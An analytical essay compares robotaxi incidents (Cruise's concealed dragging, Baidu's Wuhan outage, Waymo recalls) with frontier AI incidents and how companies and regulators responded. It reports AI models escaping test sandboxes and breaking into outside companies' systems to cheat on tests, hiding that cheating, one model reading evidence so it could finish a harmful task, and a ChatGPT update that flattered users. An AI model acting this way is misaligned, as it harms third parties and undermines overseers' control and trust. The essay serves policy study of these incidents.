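On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and drove off. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it did so.

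The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission joined NHTSA and the California agencies in investigating Cruise, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose lawyers wrote a 195-page report on how Cruise had dealt with officials. A judge at the CPUC told Cruise to file the report with its settlement offer, and Cruise made it public (Cruise, 2024).

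Cruise briefed officials the day after the accident, and its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, according to Cruise's summary of the findings. Connection problems kept some officials from seeing that part. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, because staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself", as Fortune (2024) quoted from the report. Even officials who saw the whole video may have missed the dragging, which two people familiar with the video described as easy to miss in Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). Cruise gave journalists an incomplete version because it was intent on shifting blame to the human driver.

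Quinn Emanuel blamed this on poor leadership, bad judgment, an "us versus them" attitude towards officials and a basic misunderstanding of what regulators needed to know. The lawyers did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive anyone, but they were working for Cruise and its owner. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had tried to influence NHTSA's investigation by giving the agency a false written report that left out the dragging.

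The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the accident. General Motors announced its quarterly results the same day. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every other city. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

Cruise's fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. It paid $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in the criminal case. It also reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM blamed the time and money needed to grow the business and an increasingly competitive market.

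### Baidu in Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some on elevated roads. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, but some passengers had to wait for police or company staff to reach them. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times, was cut off each time, and then needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

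The article attributes the stoppage to a failure in Baidu's cloud system. That would make it a fleet-wide fault, which affects many vehicles at once because they share software or a remote service. Local police also thought a system fault was likely. Baidu had not explained the cause by the end of April, and the public record is far less detailed than the NTSB's record of the Tempe crash.

Baidu closed its Wuhan service on 1 April and had reopened it in three districts by 3 August. Three national government agencies called in officials from every city with robotaxis or trials and told them to review safety. China then stopped issuing permits for driverless cars, according to people familiar with the matter whom Bloomberg quoted in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add cars, start new trials or enter new cities.

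On the day news of the freeze broke, Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9 percent in Hong Kong, and those of Pony.ai and WeRide fell by around 2 percent. Pony.ai and WeRide both said their existing services were running normally, so the freeze stopped only their growth. Self-driving is nearly all these two companies do, so a fall of only about 2 percent suggests that investors expected the freeze to be short.

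China reportedly resumed issuing robotaxi permits in July, at least in some cities. Momenta, another Chinese self-driving company, got one of the first new permits, for trials in Shenzhen, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

### Waymo in 2025 and 2026

Waymo has had a series of smaller problems, most of which ended in a recall, a formal safety correction filed with NHTSA. For robotaxis, a recall is often just a software update to the whole fleet, so the number of vehicles recalled is a poor measure of its cost.

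American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars stopped but sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop sign. The company had already updated every affected car by the time it filed the report in December 2025.

The update does not seem to have worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo kept driving in Austin, where schools had recorded 19 violations, and in Atlanta, where they had recorded six. But the company told St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, that it had received no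 school bus tickets since March.

In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. With so many lights out, the requests piled up and cars sat in the road. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the next day. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) likens this less dramatic failure to the Wuhan outage.

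On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica as she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. She had minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations, and neither investigation had stopped the service by late November.

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the whole industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning that a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. NHTSA asked the companies to propose solutions and planned to meet them by the end of the month. He named no company, but Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) mentions a Waymo that partly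 blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building in Dallas.

Waymo's biggest setback so far has come from freeway construction zones. In April 2026 its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled nearly 3,900 cars, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported. The software either failed to recognize the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), and later returned to the freeways.

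That fix also failed. Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In one well-publicized case in early November, three cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. At about the same time, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

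The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED that incidents had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed those in May (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). But it also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Before its cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, and there is no date for their return (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

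On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's signals until something blocked its view of the officer, and then had a collision. Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Until Waymo has a fix, its passengers must take slower routes.

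### Whether unsafe companies fall behind

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla and find that the safest company has been the most successful. Only three of the four have a clear result so far. Even if safety were unrelated to success, the safest of three companies would be the most successful one time in three.

The pattern also depends on which companies are counted, and it is much weaker if Argo AI and Baidu are included. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, never had an accident like Uber's or Cruise's, but it shut down in October 2022 because its owners decided that robotaxis would take too long to make money. Baidu stranded passengers across a city but remains the biggest robotaxi company in China.

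Companies' safety practices are also unevenly documented. The evidence about Uber's missing safety managers and rare video checks comes from an investigation prompted by a death, while no federal investigator went through Argo's training records. If a company's reputation for safety depends on whether it has had a notorious accident, and such an accident can by itself ruin a company, then reputation and success will be correlated even among equally careful companies.

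Alphabet's money could explain much of the rest. Alphabet could easily afford Waymo's losses, whereas Uber was losing money on its main business when it gave up its self-driving unit, and General Motors wanted to stop spending on Cruise. But money isn't enough either, since Apple is as rich as Alphabet and still abandoned its car project in 2024 after about a decade of work.

Uber's failure may also have had less to do with the crash than it seems. Shortly after the accident, *The New York Times* reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to drive 13 miles without a human stepping in, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600 miles. The two companies may have counted differently, but that could not explain such a large gap. Uber was already far behind because its software was weak, which also made its cars more dangerous. Weak software could therefore explain both the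 poor safety and the commercial failure, without either causing the other.

Cruise is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In October 2023 it was running hundreds of driverless cars and competing with Waymo in San Francisco on roughly equal terms. Three weeks after the accident it had no driverless cars on the road, and it never again carried a paying passenger without a human driver. Narayanan and Kapoor explain elsewhere in the essay that better software lets self-driving cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data, which improves the software further. Being stopped is especially damaging in this business because a company loses that source of improvement while its rivals keep it.

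The sequence of events at Cruise is therefore better evidence than the correlation. A company falls behind when it loses the right to operate because of an accident and its rivals keep theirs. This is a narrower claim than saying that unsafe companies fall behind, because a company could be careless for years without having an accident that leads anyone to stop it.

Tesla's robotaxi business is too small to count as evidence either way, but that could change. Tesla has plenty of money, so if it fails after a serious accident, lack of money will be a poor explanation. If it overtakes Waymo with a worse safety record, the correlation between safety and success will disappear.

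### What concealment cost Cruise

In direct payments, the crash cost Cruise more than the cover-up, although people usually say the cover-up was worse. All three fines were for what Cruise failed to tell officials, and they totaled $2.1 million. The reported payment to the injured woman was roughly four to six times as much.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise most, and both the accident and the concealment contributed to that. The DMV said it suspended them mainly because the cars were not safe for public use and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. It didn't say whether either reason alone would have been enough.

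An earlier accident gives some idea of how regulators might have responded to a crash without concealment. In August 2023 a Cruise car with a passenger collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed. The October accident was much worse, so the DMV might have imposed tighter restrictions even if Cruise had described the dragging in its first briefing. Uber lost its permission in Arizona within eight days of the Tempe crash, although nobody had accused it of hiding what the car did.

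Waymo's experience since then is consistent with the idea that openness helps. One of its cars hit a child in January 2026, and the company kept its permits. When the DMV acted in November, it withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on freeways but not on city streets. But the girl's injuries were minor, and a human driver might not have avoided her either, so the two accidents differ in too many ways for a fair comparison.

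The concealment probably hurt Cruise most after the suspension, because it made getting permission back take longer. Regulators depend on a company for video, sensor records and an explanation of what the software was doing. Once they have caught it leaving out the worst part of an accident, they have to check everything else it tells them. Cruise returned to the road in 2024 with human drivers behind the wheel, and still had no driverless service when General Motors gave up 14 months after the accident.

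General Motors might have given up on Cruise anyway, as Ford and Volkswagen did with Argo. It had spent most of the $10 billion before the accident, so that figure doesn't measure what the concealment cost. We can say only that Cruise lost its best chance of survival, that the accident alone would have hurt it badly, and that hiding the dragging made recovery much less likely.

The software engineer Dan Luu, who published a condensed version of the Quinn Emanuel report, thinks the behaviour that the lawyers condemned is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most big technology companies would have been. Cruise got into trouble because it brought those habits into a field where officials expect a full account of every accident and can shut down a company that doesn't give one. An AI company with the same habits might never find out that they are dangerous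 unless some official has a similar right to the facts.

### When one company's accident stops its rivals

The four cases give different answers on whether an accident stops competitors:

| Case | Injuries | What stopped for the company | What stopped for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | One death | All road testing, for nine months | Toyota and nuTonomy paused tests for a short time |
| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | All driverless service, for good | Nothing |
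| Baidu, 2026 | None reported | Wuhan service, for four months | New cars, trials and cities, for about three months |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | None reported | Freeway rides everywhere, still stopped | Nothing so far |

American officials mostly treated each accident as the fault of one company. After the Tempe crash, Toyota chose to pause its American road tests, and nuTonomy, a start-up, paused in Boston at the city's request, but Waymo carried on. After the Cruise accident, Waymo kept its permits and, five months later, won permission to charge fares in Los Angeles.

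Only China imposed a general stop, and the severity of the harm doesn't explain why. In December 2025 a robotaxi run by the Chinese company Hello hit two people near a crossing in Zhuzhou and trapped one underneath. The city suspended Hello's local service, while the Wuhan outage, which injured nobody, led to a national freeze.

One likely reason is that a fleet-wide fault casts doubt on every operator. When a single car hits somebody, investigators can look for the cause in that car or that company's training, but when a remote failure stops a hundred cars, officials have to check whether Pony.ai's cars would do the same. Politics probably played a part too. Even without an accident to prompt it, China had already frozen approvals for several months in late 2024 after residents of Wuhan protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs.

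A freeze on new cars hurts companies that are expanding more than those that aren't. Suppose a leader has 1,000 cars and no plans to add more, while a rival has 200 and plans to add 100 a month. A three-month freeze doesn't affect the leader but leaves the rival with 200 cars instead of 500. If the leader caused the accident, its rival still bears most of the harm. Baidu, however, did lose its Wuhan service while its competitors kept theirs.

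The threat of an industry-wide freeze could make companies care about one another's safety, because a rival's mistake could stop them too. But it also gives each company less reason to be careful, since its own caution will not protect it from a freeze that someone else causes. Companies have more reason to be careful in America, where a careful company usually keeps its permits.

China's agencies could stop every robotaxi company from growing because every new car needed a permit. A fault in one chatbot might well raise doubts about others, particularly if they share training methods, but American AI developers have no permits that officials could freeze.

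### Harm that nobody counts

The harm from a robotaxi collision is plain to see, but the harm from a blocked street is much less so. Blocked streets were the problem in Wuhan and during the San Francisco power cut, and much of NHTSA's July letter was about them. People who contrast robotaxis with AI often overlook such cases and assume that robotaxi harm is easy to see.

If each of the 100 cars in Wuhan held up 200 people for half an hour, the public lost 10,000 hours in the outage. The delay figures are invented because nobody has published real ones. People could see the stopped cars but not the missed flights and late shifts that followed, and passengers on delayed buses are unlikely to sue Baidu.

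A delayed ambulance is more serious. If a robotaxi holds one up for two minutes and the patient dies of a heart attack, the hospital will record the death as a heart attack. The car will be undamaged, and the family may never learn that it was there. Even a doctor who knew about the delay could seldom tell whether the patient would have survived without it. To estimate how many deaths such delays cause, researchers would have to compare many emergencies with and without them, as they do when studying how social media affects teenagers.

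The construction-zone incidents are also hard to interpret. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes at least 24 times in 2026 and hit no one in the incidents the company reported. The cars may avoid people even in places they shouldn't be, or Waymo may have been lucky and would eventually have hit a road worker. The DMV acted on the number of incursions without waiting for an injury.

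## Frontier AI incident reports and what followed

California could ban Waymo from its freeways without waiting for a car to hit a road worker, because Waymo needed the state's permission to drive there. AI companies have also had incidents that injured nobody, and some that may have contributed to deaths. But they don't need such permission, so they have mostly decided for themselves what to stop, and often what to investigate and publish.

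### An update that made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

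OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began switching back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could make these changes because it ran the model on its own computers. Roetzer pointed out to the Marketing AI Institute that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model.

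OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked good on their own. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. The company thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It called this an early assessment, and outsiders couldn't test it without the training data. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, a federal agency reconstructed what Uber's software had done.

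OpenAI had tested the update before launch. The automated test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. No test measured flattery specifically, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update because of the good test results and user feedback, and later called that the wrong decision.

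The trial, a staged release to a small number of users, failed to catch the fault. People tend to like a model that agrees with them, so the fault looked like an improvement in the results. Waymo has less trouble with this because few passengers give higher ratings for driving errors such as entering a construction zone.

Nobody outside OpenAI forced it to withdraw the update, and ChatGPT stayed available throughout. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

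Customers may even have pushed the other way. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying users within days. This was the earlier, less flattering version, but many of those users had missed its warmth.

### Deaths and the proof of cause

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son and guided him to his death. His father told a Senate panel that the company had put speed and market share ahead of young people's safety (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI has answered in court that ChatGPT urged Raine more than 100 times to seek help. Raine had used an earlier version of GPT-4o, so the rollback can't have fixed any fault his parents allege.

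Other families have since sued, and OpenAI now faces more than a dozen private suits. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue. Eleven days later, New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). On 14 October, eight more state attorneys general sued. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicides and violence.

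Florida has also opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI says that it will cooperate with the states and that it has strengthened protections for young and vulnerable users.

A family suing a company over a death generally has to prove that the company did something wrong, such as selling a defective product or failing to warn of a danger. The family also has to prove that the death would probably not have happened otherwise, and that the wrongdoing and the death are connected closely enough for the law to hold the company responsible.

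A crash video usually makes it immediately clear whether the harm would have happened anyway. If the Uber car had stopped, the woman in Tempe would have reached the other side of the road. The video doesn't settle who was at fault, and people could reasonably divide the blame between Uber and the employee who was watching television.

A chat transcript can be as detailed as a car's sensor log, since it records every word on both sides, but it doesn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Someone who spends months discussing suicide with ChatGPT may have been ill beforehand, and may also have been talking to friends, doctors and strangers online. With some exceptions, courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to what anyone else did earlier.

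Statistics are of limited help in proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Suppose that 100 people in a group of vulnerable users would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot, and 130 die with one. The chatbot has caused 30 deaths, but the chance that any particular death was one of them is 23 percent, and a civil court requires more than 50 percent. If the families had no other evidence, all 130 would lose. If 250 people had died, the chance would be 60 percent and all 250 families could win, including 100 whose relatives would have died anyway.

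A chatbot may also talk some people out of suicide. If 100 people would have died without it, and it prevented 40 of those deaths but caused 30 others, the total would fall to 90. The company could truthfully say that its product saved lives, even though 30 families would have lost someone because of it. A court therefore has to look at the individual conversation: the model's replies, whether they discouraged the person from seeking help, and how soon afterwards the person acted.

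In the best-known earlier case, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. A federal judge in Florida let the suit proceed in May 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no jury had to decide what caused the death. Companies can therefore pay for this kind of harm before anyone has established the cause.

The states have an easier route, because a consumer-protection case depends mainly on whether a company deceived its customers. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Florida could prove that without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. General evidence also counts for more in such a case. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public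 safety risks* mentions an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told people "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That finding does little to explain why one teenager died, but it is relevant to whether OpenAI described its product honestly.

If a state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it offers ChatGPT to children. Such an order would resemble the DMV's restrictions on Waymo, except that the DMV acted within days of the last incursions and the courts will probably take years.

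### Break-ins during security tests

AI companies test whether their models can hack by giving them practice targets. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that should have been sealed and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking to measure what the models could do without them.

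Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude had also entered real companies' systems. Meta confirmed a similar incident in August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed one of its own in September, four months after it happened, as Willison (2026) noted.

| Company | Whose systems its models entered | Who found or disclosed it | Explanation so far |
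|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, and accounts on several other services | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July; OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July | The models exploited an unknown software flaw |
| Anthropic | Several organizations, in four incidents | Anthropic, on 30 July and 9 September | A mistaken internet connection, biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Meta | One company | Meta, on 5 August | A configuration error |
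| Google | Three companies | Google, in September | The tests took place at an outside firm |

OpenAI's models carried out the largest intrusion. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems.

It is still unclear when OpenAI noticed. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's and relying on press reports, wrote in a letter that the company had no idea until Hugging Face detected the break-in and reported it to the FBI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true if somebody at OpenAI saw an alert without realizing what it meant. An investigator with access to the company's internal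 messages could probably settle the matter quickly.

Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed after a closer look. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures. Anthropic had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude wrote in its reasoning that the systems it found were part of the exercise, and Anthropic largely accepted that Claude believed this.

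Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation. Its researchers had rerun the most worrying incident from various points, each time changing the evidence shown to the model, Claude Mythos 5. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might do harm and usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it finish the task.

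After the Tempe crash, Volvo similarly simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Rerunning a model is cheaper than staging a crash, and it lets researchers vary one detail at a time. But the model may recognize that the rerun is a simulation. Anthropic was therefore cautious about another result, in which two newer models took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time in a replica of the incident, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

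An outside firm, Irregular, built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents and ran the test in Google's. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* treats this as a supply-chain problem, and Willison lists Meta and OpenAI among the companies with similar incidents involving the firm. This reliance on a shared supplier is the nearest AI equivalent to the fleet-wide fault in Wuhan, except that the weak point was outside the AI companies and affected rivals at the same time. It can't explain every incident, because OpenAI's models broke out of OpenAI's own test environment.

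### What the companies paused

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. This kind of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but it can also teach the model to cheat. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI paused training only partly because of the break-in. It also had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, which committed the company to pausing at that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August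 that OpenAI still intended to release Astra, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of trouble. It later paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 22 September METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic was evidently preparing new models for release again within two months.

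Anthropic's pause is the best evidence that one AI company's incident can slow a rival. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own records, and it paused because of the incidents it found there. Those incidents caused most of the delay, and Anthropic might have carried on if it had found none. The Chinese freeze on robotaxi permits, by contrast, stopped Pony.ai and WeRide from growing even though their own cars were running normally.

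Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought the two companies were competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. By early September, only those two had announced such a pause. Meta had promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026), but Meta and Google gained any advantage there was in not pausing.

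That advantage was probably small. In Gan's model, falling two weeks behind two evenly matched rivals lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize by less than one percentage point. Ongoing monitoring may be a greater burden. OpenAI now runs an automated system that watches its models for signs of trouble, and estimates that this takes extra computing equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing being monitored.

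Officials sought a broader halt than the companies did. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to "immediately cease and desist" from hacking tests of this kind until it could show that it ran them safely. But the letter was only a request, and the attorneys general had no permit to suspend. Stopping the tests would also have a drawback, because companies use them to learn whether a model is too dangerous to release.

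State officials have sometimes treated a problem at one chatbot company as a problem for all of them. In December 2025, after several deaths, 42 attorneys general demanded better safeguards from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI and smaller firms, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The letter didn't stop any company's releases either.

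### Who can demand the evidence

For the fullest outside inquiry into the OpenAI break-in, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices by invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI set the scope. The researchers could examine how the models behaved up to 13 July, but they did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, or how the company had handled its own investigation.

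OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR says that its only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, and that the report discloses any other removal important to its conclusions. It also praises the company for answering questions and twice inviting the researchers back with more data. But METR admits that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of its drafting decisions. The NTSB doesn't have this concern because it can investigate without an invitation.

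Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader, though still voluntary. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

The NTSB can subpoena records and question employees. Philip Koopman explains in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that it is a neutral investigator and not a regulator, so its recommendations aren't binding, and that its final reports often take one to two years. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a similar body for AI. They argue in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what happened at OpenAI.

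Several American officials have sought information from OpenAI, but they may lack either the power to compel it or the staff to interpret it. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company under consumer-protection law, with a deadline of 14 September, according to Inzonex's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI*. A state prosecutor can compel evidence but may have no staff who can make sense of a thousand very long transcripts. Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Representative Greg Casar had asked for the models' logs and complained that OpenAI failed to release them. Individual members of Congress can't compel an answer, though a committee can issue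 a subpoena.

The European Commission comes closest to having both. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developer of a powerful general-purpose model, test the model itself, and fine a company that refuses. Its power over an internal prototype not sold in Europe is less clear, and one of the models in the OpenAI break-in was a prototype the company never meant to release.

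Before anyone can investigate an incident, somebody has to report it. Three laws require AI developers to do so:

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
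| New York | Broadly the same incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |

The California law would probably not cover most of the incidents described here. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An update that makes a model flatter users doesn't qualify, and neither would a single suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. The break-ins injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report its own only if the models' attempts to hide their cheating counted as deceiving the company, which is debatable.

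The EU definition is wider because it includes deaths that an AI system indirectly caused. The voluntary code also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

All three laws require the developer to judge whether its model contributed to a harm before reporting it. NHTSA's crash rule instead requires a robotaxi company to report certain crashes that happen while its system is driving, whatever the cause, and officials determine the cause afterwards. An AI version might require a report whenever a model escapes a test environment, even if it does no damage. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Meta called for federal disclosure duties for tests of this kind. There would be many incidents to report, since METR has already documented 44 in which AI agents defied their users, broke out of tests or faked results,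 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### What a company risks by staying silent

Cruise hid the worst part of its accident from officials, but they could still have learned about it from the injured woman, the many possible witnesses on the street, or a video that regulators could demand. When Anthropic tried to notify the organizations Claude had broken into, the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins, and they might never have known if Anthropic and Irregular had kept quiet.

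Suppose that admitting an incident costs a company $10 million, and that hiding it costs $50 million, but only if somebody finds out. If the chance of discovery is 90 percent, hiding it costs $45 million on average, so the company is better off admitting it. If the chance is 10 percent, hiding it costs $5 million on average, which is less than admitting it. Cruise probably faced a high chance of discovery, whether or not its executives realized it, and Anthropic may have faced a low one. Anthropic published its report anyway, perhaps because it wants customers to see it as the careful company, and perhaps because OpenAI had already published one.

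Candour can also create legal risk. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update was unusually frank, and Florida now quotes the company's own words about the model against it in a complaint. That may lead general counsels to advise disclosing less about future incidents.

OpenAI has faced pressure from many directions to release more detail on the break-in. Executives at other AI companies were demanding it within days, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI eventually published a 37-page technical report alongside METR's longer one. No critic has shown that OpenAI lied to an official, as Cruise did, so OpenAI's experience can't show what consequences a proven cover-up would have.

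California's law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Cruise's fines were trivial compared with the loss of its permits, but California has no AI permit to revoke, and the fine alone would be trivial for a company valued at around a trillion dollars. The lesson that concealing an accident does a company more harm than the accident itself therefore has little support so far in American AI. It could hold in the EU, where the Commission can restrict a model as well as fine its developer.

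### Visible harm and traceable causes

Noticing a harm is different from being able to trace its cause, but the usual contrast between visible robotaxi harm and diffuse AI harm mixes the two.

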